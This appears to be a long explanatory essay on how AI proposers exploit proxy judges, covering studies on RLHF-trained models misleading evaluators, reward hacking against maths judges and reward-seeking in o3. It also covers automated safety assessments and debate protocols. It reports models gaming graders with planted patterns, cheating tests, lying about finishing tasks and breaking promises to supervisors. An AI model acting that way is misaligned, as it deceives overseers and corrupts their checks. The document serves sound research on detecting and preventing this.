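In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that designs with this structure are doomed. They consider an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that scores them, and assume that the actor chooses plans mainly or only for their score. If a plan that confuses the grader scores higher than any honest plan, the actor prefers the confusing one. So the actor searches for inputs that fool the grader, even if the designers gave it exactly the motive they intended. This makes the optimizer's curse much worse, because a capable actor can look for the grader's errors directly.

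They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about doing both. In the other, he cares only about whether his mother would judge his plans to be hard-working and well-behaved, so he consults a model of her in his head. The two boys behave alike at first. Then the second boy realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and that his model of her rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. He starts to spend less effort on schoolwork and more on being near the gym.

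As he becomes much smarter, he finds stranger errors in the model. Perhaps if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a particular angle, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy could find the same trick, but he has no reason to look for it, because it isn't hard work or good behaviour.

Turner and Baker doubt that a more thoughtful grader would solve the problem. They imagine "amplified humans" who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. The number of possible plans is enormous, and people are not secure against every input, so some long sequence of actions would probably impair these humans' thinking and make them stop early and report a huge number. Turner and Baker also doubt that judging a plan is easier than writing one when the writer knows how the judge thinks.

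The conclusion depends heavily on the actor's motive. Turner and Baker criticise an AI whose decisions aim at the grade. They explicitly don't criticise using a grader in training, since a model trained on good grades may come to care about the work itself. Arthur does seem to aim at the grade, because he takes whichever action has the highest expected rating. Christiano had noticed the problem, and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed too. Hugh would disapprove of a step like "look for actions that Hugh will misunderstand", so Arthur would never take it.

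That would help with deliberate searches, as long as Hugh can understand the steps. It would not help much if each step looked innocent and the city then selected the highest-scoring of a million results. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, on Christiano's research programme, gives a broader reason for optimism. An AI with a roughly correct understanding of human preferences would still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, so people could correct the remaining errors. This seems plausible for an AI that acts on its understanding of what people want. But an AI that wants a particular verdict could understand that people dislike manipulation and still have a reason to manipulate them.

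The argument also depends on how widely the AI searches. There are about 10^2000 ways to fill a page with 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so it would be surprising if none of them misled a given reader. But if only one page in 10^30 does, a proposer that writes a trillion pages at random has about a one in 10^18 chance of producing one. To find one, it needs a signal that it is getting closer, such as a detailed model of the reader or a score that rises gradually.

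The evidence from present-day judges is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found no extreme scores in two reward models, but a single brace fooled the maths judge. Capping the score would prevent a rating of ten million, but Turner and Baker expect that many bad plans would still reach the maximum. Their argument gives good reason to avoid an AI whose overriding goal is the panel's approval, but it doesn't establish that a limited search by an AI with other goals will fail in the same way.

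The boy in the story is also exploiting his *model* of his mother, and his real mother might be baffled by the symbols on the blackboard. Similarly, it is a good idea to show the winning draft to the real engineer, because that would catch a draft that only the simulated engineer would approve.

### How a false conclusion gets through

An argument can mislead a judge by leaving out evidence, even if it contains no mysterious symbols and every statement in it is true. Suppose the city has tested a set of water rules in 20 simulated droughts, and the rules did well in 8 and badly in 12. Sound rules would do well in two-thirds of such tests and unsound rules in one-third, so each good result doubles the odds that the rules are sound and each bad result halves them. A judge that starts at even odds and sees all 20 results should conclude that the rules have about a 6% chance of being sound. If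 the proposer reports only the 8 successes and the judge takes them for the whole record, that figure becomes 99.6%. The judge can guard against this if it thinks to ask how many tests there were and can check the answer.

Long arguments create a different problem. Suppose a judge rejects a 50-step argument if any step looks wrong. If it wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will approve only 36% of sound arguments. To approve 90% of them, it must wrongly object to only about 0.2% of sound steps. Unless it gets better at telling sound steps from flawed ones, it can do this only by objecting less readily, which makes it more likely to miss a flawed step. A proposer with a false conclusion needs to get only one flawed step past the judge, and can put it wherever it expects the judge to be most likely to miss it.

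The judge may also be evaluating a kind of material on which nobody has established its accuracy, as when a simulation tested on surveys evaluates a long draft and a polished defence of it. Tor Økland Barstad, who has proposed a way of checking AI-written arguments, points out a difficulty in testing this. To measure how well a simulation predicts people's reactions to such arguments, researchers would ordinarily show the arguments to real people, but they may not want to if the arguments might manipulate those people.

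Style alone can raise a score. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges by adding persuasive language to incorrect solutions to maths problems from six benchmarks. All 14 were notably susceptible, often giving the incorrect solutions higher scores than they deserved. The effect persisted when a judge compared two solutions side by side, and certain prompts only partly reduced it. A covering note about the next thirty years of a water system contains fewer steps that a careful judge can check than a maths solution does.

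### Whether approval training taught models to mislead people

The best-known evidence that training can produce misleading arguments comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). A model had chosen one of the answers and written an argument for it. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

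None of these people supplied the reward during training. One reading model trained against a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The programming model got a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with those of human evaluators at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), so by that standard it was a good proxy judge.

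Human approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates below cover questions where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, imitation of human judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
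| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were no less diligent after the model was trained, using their full three minutes on the reading task as before and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments contained more convincing invented statistics, selective quotations and subtle causal fallacies, and contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. In one comparison, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

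A later replication raises serious doubts about the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the story, so nothing rewarded correct answers either. Under these conditions, it is unsurprising that the model learned to sound right.

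Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50%. When they left out the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

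The replicators didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two versions of the experiment. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another account of the replication, says the replicators would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

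Wen and colleagues replied that cutting text is common in training software. They had left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. That situation is realistic, but their paper had presented the experiment as standard practice without mentioning that the model itself usually lacked the information it needed. The reading figures therefore aren't good evidence about ordinary training from human feedback. They may be more relevant to cases where neither the proposer nor the judge can see the facts that decide the question. A panel that votes on drought rules years before a drought is partly in that position, though the same percentages wouldn't necessarily apply to it.

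### Misleading safety assessments without scheming

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think a similar problem could affect decisions about whether advanced AI is safe. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the system, which then helps to assess its successor.

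The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. It argues that their assessments could still be convincing and badly wrong, because the research involves judgments that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong. One such judgment is how much we can infer from an honesty test about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test.

Training on human approval changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, 80 that reviewers notice and 20 that they don't. If training removes 76 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 24 remain. The reports are much better overall, but the share of errors that reviewers can't see has risen from 20% to 83%. Reviewers who used to find 80 mistakes now find four, and may conclude that the work is nearly flawless even though it has as many hidden errors as before. It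 would be worse if training also turned some noticeable mistakes into less noticeable ones, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible.

They expect agents to make some mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human researchers probably wouldn't do that. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

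The assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct. Suppose the odds that a new system is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions like this, and a reviewer who checks each paper separately won't notice the problem.

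Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a hypothetical medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. In most fields, later work gradually corrects such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

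The paper is an argument about what could happen, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written safety research compared with human-written research. The evidence about current models concerns cruder failures, many fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The paper proposes a more informative experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

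### Arguing for both sides

Barstad proposes a way to test a judge without knowing the right answers. An AI breaks its argument into small steps, and another system predicts whether human reviewers would accept each one. A scoring rule combines the predictions. The AI then has to produce the two highest-scoring arguments it can, one for a claim and one for the opposite claim. If both scores are high, the scoring rule has what Barstad calls "wiggle room", and a high score is not a good reason to believe the conclusion.

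The city could try this with the clause about schedules by having one AI argue that the clause can't give the system new powers and another argue that it can. If the simulated panel accepts both arguments, the city learns that the panel's approval is very unreliable on this question, without having to decide what the clause means. Unlike in a debate between AIs, the judge doesn't have to choose a winner, and reviewers can assess each step without knowing what the whole argument is for.

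The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that a judge can avoid accepting contradictory conclusions and still be wrong. The procedure doesn't reveal whether the reviewers lack the expertise to answer the smaller questions. Physicists who believed in the aether might have passed the test by accepting a careful argument for it and rejecting every argument against it. A panel that always misreads the clause about schedules in the same way would also pass.

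Barstad agreed that passing is necessary but not sufficient. He replied that restrictions on the scoring rule could make consistent errors unlikely. The rule would have to be short, use only a limited set of general questions about each step, and have no information about the argument's intended conclusion. He compared a rule that is reliable except on a few chosen topics to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons. Such a bowl is harder to make than one that doesn't leak, so if simplicity counts towards the score, AIs competing to write the best rule should tend to write the reliable one.

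He would also check whether two permitted rules that each pass the test can support opposite conclusions. He would then have AIs try to build high-scoring arguments for false claims that people can check safely, such as predictions about the output of a computer program. A rule that supports those claims is clearly unreliable.

This works better against deliberate trickery than against shared human error. A scoring rule may well need extra code to protect one particular falsehood, but a short, general rule that relies on reviewers' predicted answers will automatically include any tendency they share, such as trusting confident statistics or overlooking how two clauses interact. Checkable claims can expose such a tendency only if it affects those claims too.

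The test also requires both AIs to try as hard as they can. A proposer that wanted the clause approved could write a weak argument against it, making the panel appear consistent. Barstad assumed a system that earnestly maximises its score on every request, and left open how to build one. Rewarding a separate AI for each side would give both a reason to try, although copies of the same model might still overlook the same argument. Convincing arguments for opposite conclusions are therefore strong evidence against a judge, but failing to find them is much weaker evidence in its favour.

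## Which blind spots a trained model actually finds

An audit can list dozens of inputs that a judge wrongly accepts without showing which ones a model will learn to exploit. Training can only reward what the model produces. If a judge approved every rulebook written in Latin, this would do no harm as long as the proposer never wrote in Latin.

Lyu and colleagues turned this observation into a number that researchers can calculate before training starts. *Exposure* is how often the model produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards for that pattern per step.

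In one training run, 2.13% of the model's answers to hard maths problems contained no maths, only an authoritative claim to be correct. The judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems. At 256 answers per step, this pattern should have earned about 3.3 undeserved rewards per step (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61). The judge accepted another pattern, which mentioned a proof without giving one, on 90% of problems. But the model produced it only 0.59% of the time, so it should have earned about 1.4 rewards per step. The model learned the claim of authority first, at step 60, though someone who had audited only the judge would have expected it to learn the missing proof first. The prediction recorded before training was step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

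### Thirty-six runs against seven judges

The main experiment consisted of 36 runs. In each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The judge received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. A separate program, hidden from the model, checked which answers were actually correct.

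Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns that earlier researchers had used to fool judges, such as stray symbols, text made to look like a system message and bare assertions of correctness. On its own, the model produced these in only 19 of 174,760 answers. So before the main training, the researchers briefly trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three starting models this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This changed how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

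Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three starting models, and hard or easy problems. Nine more runs tested three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted patterns. For each pattern, the measure was the share of the model's answers to test problems that were wrong in that way and got past the judge. The pattern counted as exploited when this share rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

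The trained model exploited blind spots in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

| Predictor | Named the first exploit (of 12 runs) | Told exploited patterns from unexploited ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
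| Frequency alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Low overall accuracy of the judge | – | 0.379 |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure here, because a model can't gain from a pattern that the judge rejects. The rate is much worse at predicting which of several accepted patterns the model will learn first.

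In this group, a judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to how easily it could be exploited. The 97.9% accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate but accepted the brace on 13%. On hard problems, all three starting models learned to exploit the more accurate judge, while only one learned to exploit the less accurate judge.

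A judge's size was not a reliable guide to its blind spots either. The smallest judge, a specialised answer checker with half a billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. A much newer judge with 35 billion parameters accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. Another new judge, with 27 billion parameters, accepted only two of the 14 patterns, on 1.5% and 0.4% of problems. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it, because even its worst blind spot would have earned less than one reward every five steps.

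The 12 successes come from only three starting models, so they aren't 12 independent results. The researchers therefore made six more starting models, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different first exploit than either the false-positive rate or the frequency did. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six, and also in three of four runs in which the researchers blocked one pattern.

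In four of the six extra runs, the model first exploited the pattern that fooled the judge less often, and in three of those four the other pattern later took over. The training procedure reinforces an answer only if it scores better than the average of the model's answers to the same problem. Once most answers use a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate, the average is close to 61% and the pattern stops gaining. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still beats that average, provided the model hasn't stopped producing it. So the model's habits largely determine where exploitation begins, but over a longer run the judge's worst blind spots may matter more.

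### Why hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation appeared in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, showed no exploitation, even though some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step.

The way training assigns credit probably explains most of this. The model answers each problem eight times. If the judge accepts a share q of those answers, each accepted one gets a weight of

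√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An exploit has a weight of about 2.47 if it is the only success among eight answers, but about 0.35 if six others also succeed, so its effect on training is only a seventh as large. The actual difference was smaller. The vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of answers to hard problems and just under two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so each successful exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

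On easy problems, training can even make an exploit rarer. If the judge accepts 65% of the model's ordinary answers but only 61% of its claims of authority, those claims do worse than average. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not account for the whole result.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a proxy judge to supervise difficult work. If the panel rarely approves honest drafts of the water rules, an empty draft that it wrongly approves will do better than almost all of them. A proposer gains less from an empty draft when the panel approves a reasonable share of honest ones.

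The planting calls for more caution. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold. Even if all 19 of the model's natural lapses had belonged to one pattern, and the judge had accepted it every time, its exposure would have been below 0.03. The time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Extending the fitted relationship to an exposure that low would put exploitation after more than 11,000 steps, though this is far outside the data. This is not good evidence that rare patterns are harmless in long training runs. Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which cheating in about 1% of fine-tuning examples was enough to make it reappear later in training.

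Exposure also covers only patterns that someone has thought to measure. When the task is maths with whole-number answers, fourteen known strings are easy to count. A larger model might find patterns outside that list. The ways a forty-page rulebook can mislead a panel are much harder to list in advance.

### Judge strength and fluent mistakes

The judges in Wang's experiments had no reference answer, so they had to decide whether a solution looked correct. The models trained against them learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes, like the one with the wrong final sum. Wang found no meaningless strings of the kind that fooled the other judges.

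These mistakes occurred without anyone planting them. Early in training, the smaller of the two models answered about 78% of problems incorrectly, and one weak judge accepted 45% of wrong answers. About 35% of all answers, or 22 of the 64 in each step, were therefore both wrong and acceptable to the judge. The comparison with exposure is rough because this judge gave graded scores, but it shows how common an ordinary blind spot can be. A model that makes many ordinary mistakes will very quickly produce some that the judge accepts.

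The table shows the results of training this half-billion-parameter model against seven judges. Before training, it solved 33% of held-out problems. "Discrimination" is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge (parameters) | Discrimination | False-positive rate at start | Steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
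| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

When the same model was trained on real correctness instead, it finished at 32%. The weaker judges had therefore rewarded it for getting worse.

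The model generally had less success exploiting judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 pairings of model and judge (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of judges, the model had less success against the larger judge. Across families, size was a poor guide to how exploitable a judge was, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Even the best judge ended up accepting nearly half of all wrong answers, about three times its original rate.

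Wang found that a wider capability gap between judge and model did not slow exploitation, contrary to what some researchers expect. In pairs chosen in advance, the half-billion-parameter model trained against a judge 6.3 times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge 4.9 times its size. The judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its initial value to 100% in about 26 steps with the smaller model and about 90 with the larger one. A comparison between two other pairings pointed the same way.

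That is evidence against a simple version of the gap theory, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's strength. The judge was at least as large as the model in 11 of them, and in the other it was smaller but solved about as many problems (58.5% compared with the model's 61%). The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a proposer that is far more capable than its judge, the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

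Wang also tested whether the exploits worked on a judge that the model had never trained against. A Llama judge with 3 billion parameters rescored answers that had been graded as wrong but had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge gained little or nothing, while those that had fooled the two stronger judges closed between 7% and 36% of the distance to full acceptance. Some of the answers that fooled the stronger judges were correct, but the grading program had misread them.

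So a second judge from another family would catch many of these exploits, especially those a model developed against a weak judge. It would help less with plausible mistakes that both judges accept. Because no model was trained against both judges together, the check doesn't show how long that protection would last once a search optimized for approval from both.

### Learning the general aim of pleasing the grader

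Using exposure means treating a pattern's frequency as a habit the model already has. But a model may also produce a pattern because it has learned, from reading about its grader, that the grader favors it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic had a model read documents describing 52 supposed errors in the reward models that developers use for training, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to do whatever reward models score highly, not just 47 separate tricks.

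An audit of habits would miss this. Suppose a proposer puts a certain kind of concealed power in one draft out of 10,000. The exposure from these clauses is tiny, even if the panel overlooks every one. But if the proposer aims at approval and then reads a newspaper article about the panel's weakness, it may put the clause in every draft without any further training.

The Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained their model to behave like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning also produces this behaviour. A *reward-seeking* model, in their sense, represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues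 its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The method changes what a model believes and then tests how it behaves. It trains two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the difference between the copies measures how much the grader's supposed preferences outweigh the leadership's.

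The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They included two conflicting authorities because an earlier version of the method, which described only one, gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style.

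They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones against users, leadership and EU law alike. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

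Because coding style is harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise only 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

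The 87% was close to how often the late version broke the promise before it had read any documents. The 9% is probably more striking. Believing the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its word, even though it also believed its developers wanted the task finished. An honesty test that the model recognised as a test could therefore greatly overstate its honesty.

The researchers ran the same evaluation on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks where they could earn rewards by editing the tests. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned more than one way to cheat.

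Turner and Baker objected to an AI that aims at the grade, but not to using grades in training. The o3 results suggest that training on grades can push a model some way towards aiming at the grade.

The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues first tried their method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model might mean only that the documents were badly written. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The rise during training is more convincing than the absolute figures, because any bias in the documents applied to early and late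 versions alike.

### Judges of open-ended work

A maths answer is right or wrong, so researchers can measure how often a judge makes mistakes. A rulebook is more like a research proposal, in that experts disagree about its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone and then discussed it in pairs. At first, their preferences between proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments the researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For these pairs, they estimated that another researcher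 would agree with the label 77% of the time.

The best language model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as 41%, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the best model and the human estimate is more reliable.

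Some of the errors were consistent. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. That figure and its overall score imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

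Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a proposer could exploit a bias like this. It could restate the question, address every part in order, and win against a better idea that approached the problem differently. *TASTE* measures the judges' accuracy, but nobody trained a model against them, so it doesn't measure how quickly a search would find their blind spots. Wang's results suggest that a search would find them quickly in judges this weak.

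The labels record researchers' preferences, which may not match what turns out to be good research. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but the other models tested at several settings did not improve consistently with more effort.

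## Making the judge harder to mislead

A judge that struggles to compare two research proposals might do better if someone pointed out the flaws in each. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second AI. The two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who won. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

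In the water case, the proposer might say that its draft guarantees supply to hospitals. The critic replies that clause 31, on routine schedule updates, lets the AI move hospitals to a lower priority. The proposer answers that clause 4 overrides clause 31. The panel then has to read two clauses instead of forty pages. This helps only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question.

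### Why a short debate could settle a long question

Their theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Treat the judge as a program H whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI supplies a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can answer the questions in NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. With a critic, the proposer wins on question q if it can find an answer x that survives every objection y:

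∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

Suppose the proposer claims to know how full the reservoir will be after a million simulated hours under its rules, and the critic disagrees. The proposer states the level at the halfway point, and the critic picks the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single hour, which an engineer can check by hand. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the simulation has no randomness.

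The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never gets a simple question wrong. In the original paper's only experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels from images of handwritten digits to a classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters describing a rulebook, though, the agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

### Flaws that neither side can find

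The critic in the reservoir example can find the mistake by running the simulation, but in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can locate it. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims it is prime. A quick test shows the claim is false, but the debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. To show which range does, the critic would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If the debater divides the range the critic picks into ten, and then does so once more, a critic who guesses each time will succeed one time in a thousand.

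A long rulebook could produce the same stalemate. The critic may have good reason to think that some combination of clauses gives the AI new powers, because nearly every draft of that length has had such a combination. But the critic can't identify it when the proposer asks.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job so that the critic doesn't have to say where the flaw is. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. Alice gains in proportion to the discrepancy, but only if she named the right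 direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick at the next level, he is off by about 1 point, so she earns very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

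If Alice answers correctly and her argument meets the two conditions below, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For any strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Her best strategy is therefore to answer correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra computing power grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the extra computing power by about seven million, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

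The first condition is that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The second, called *stability*, is that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then ρ = 4 for the conclusion that most of them do.

Many safety claims are much more fragile. Suppose the proposer claims that none of the draft's 256 clauses lets the AI extend its own powers. A wrong answer about any one clause overturns the conclusion. If Alice splits the list in half eight times, ρ is 2 at each level and her guaranteed payoff for honesty is only 1/512. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate, training would then need on the order of ρ^d, or 256, debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking every clause. If the argument is more fragile than the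 protocol allows for, Bob can defeat it even when it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected. The corrected theorem still has demanding conditions. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, each condition must hold for all but about one question in 25,600 to guarantee more than 95% correct answers after ideal training. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not the verdict in any one debate, so it suits a system that answers thousands of questions a day better than a city adopting one rulebook.

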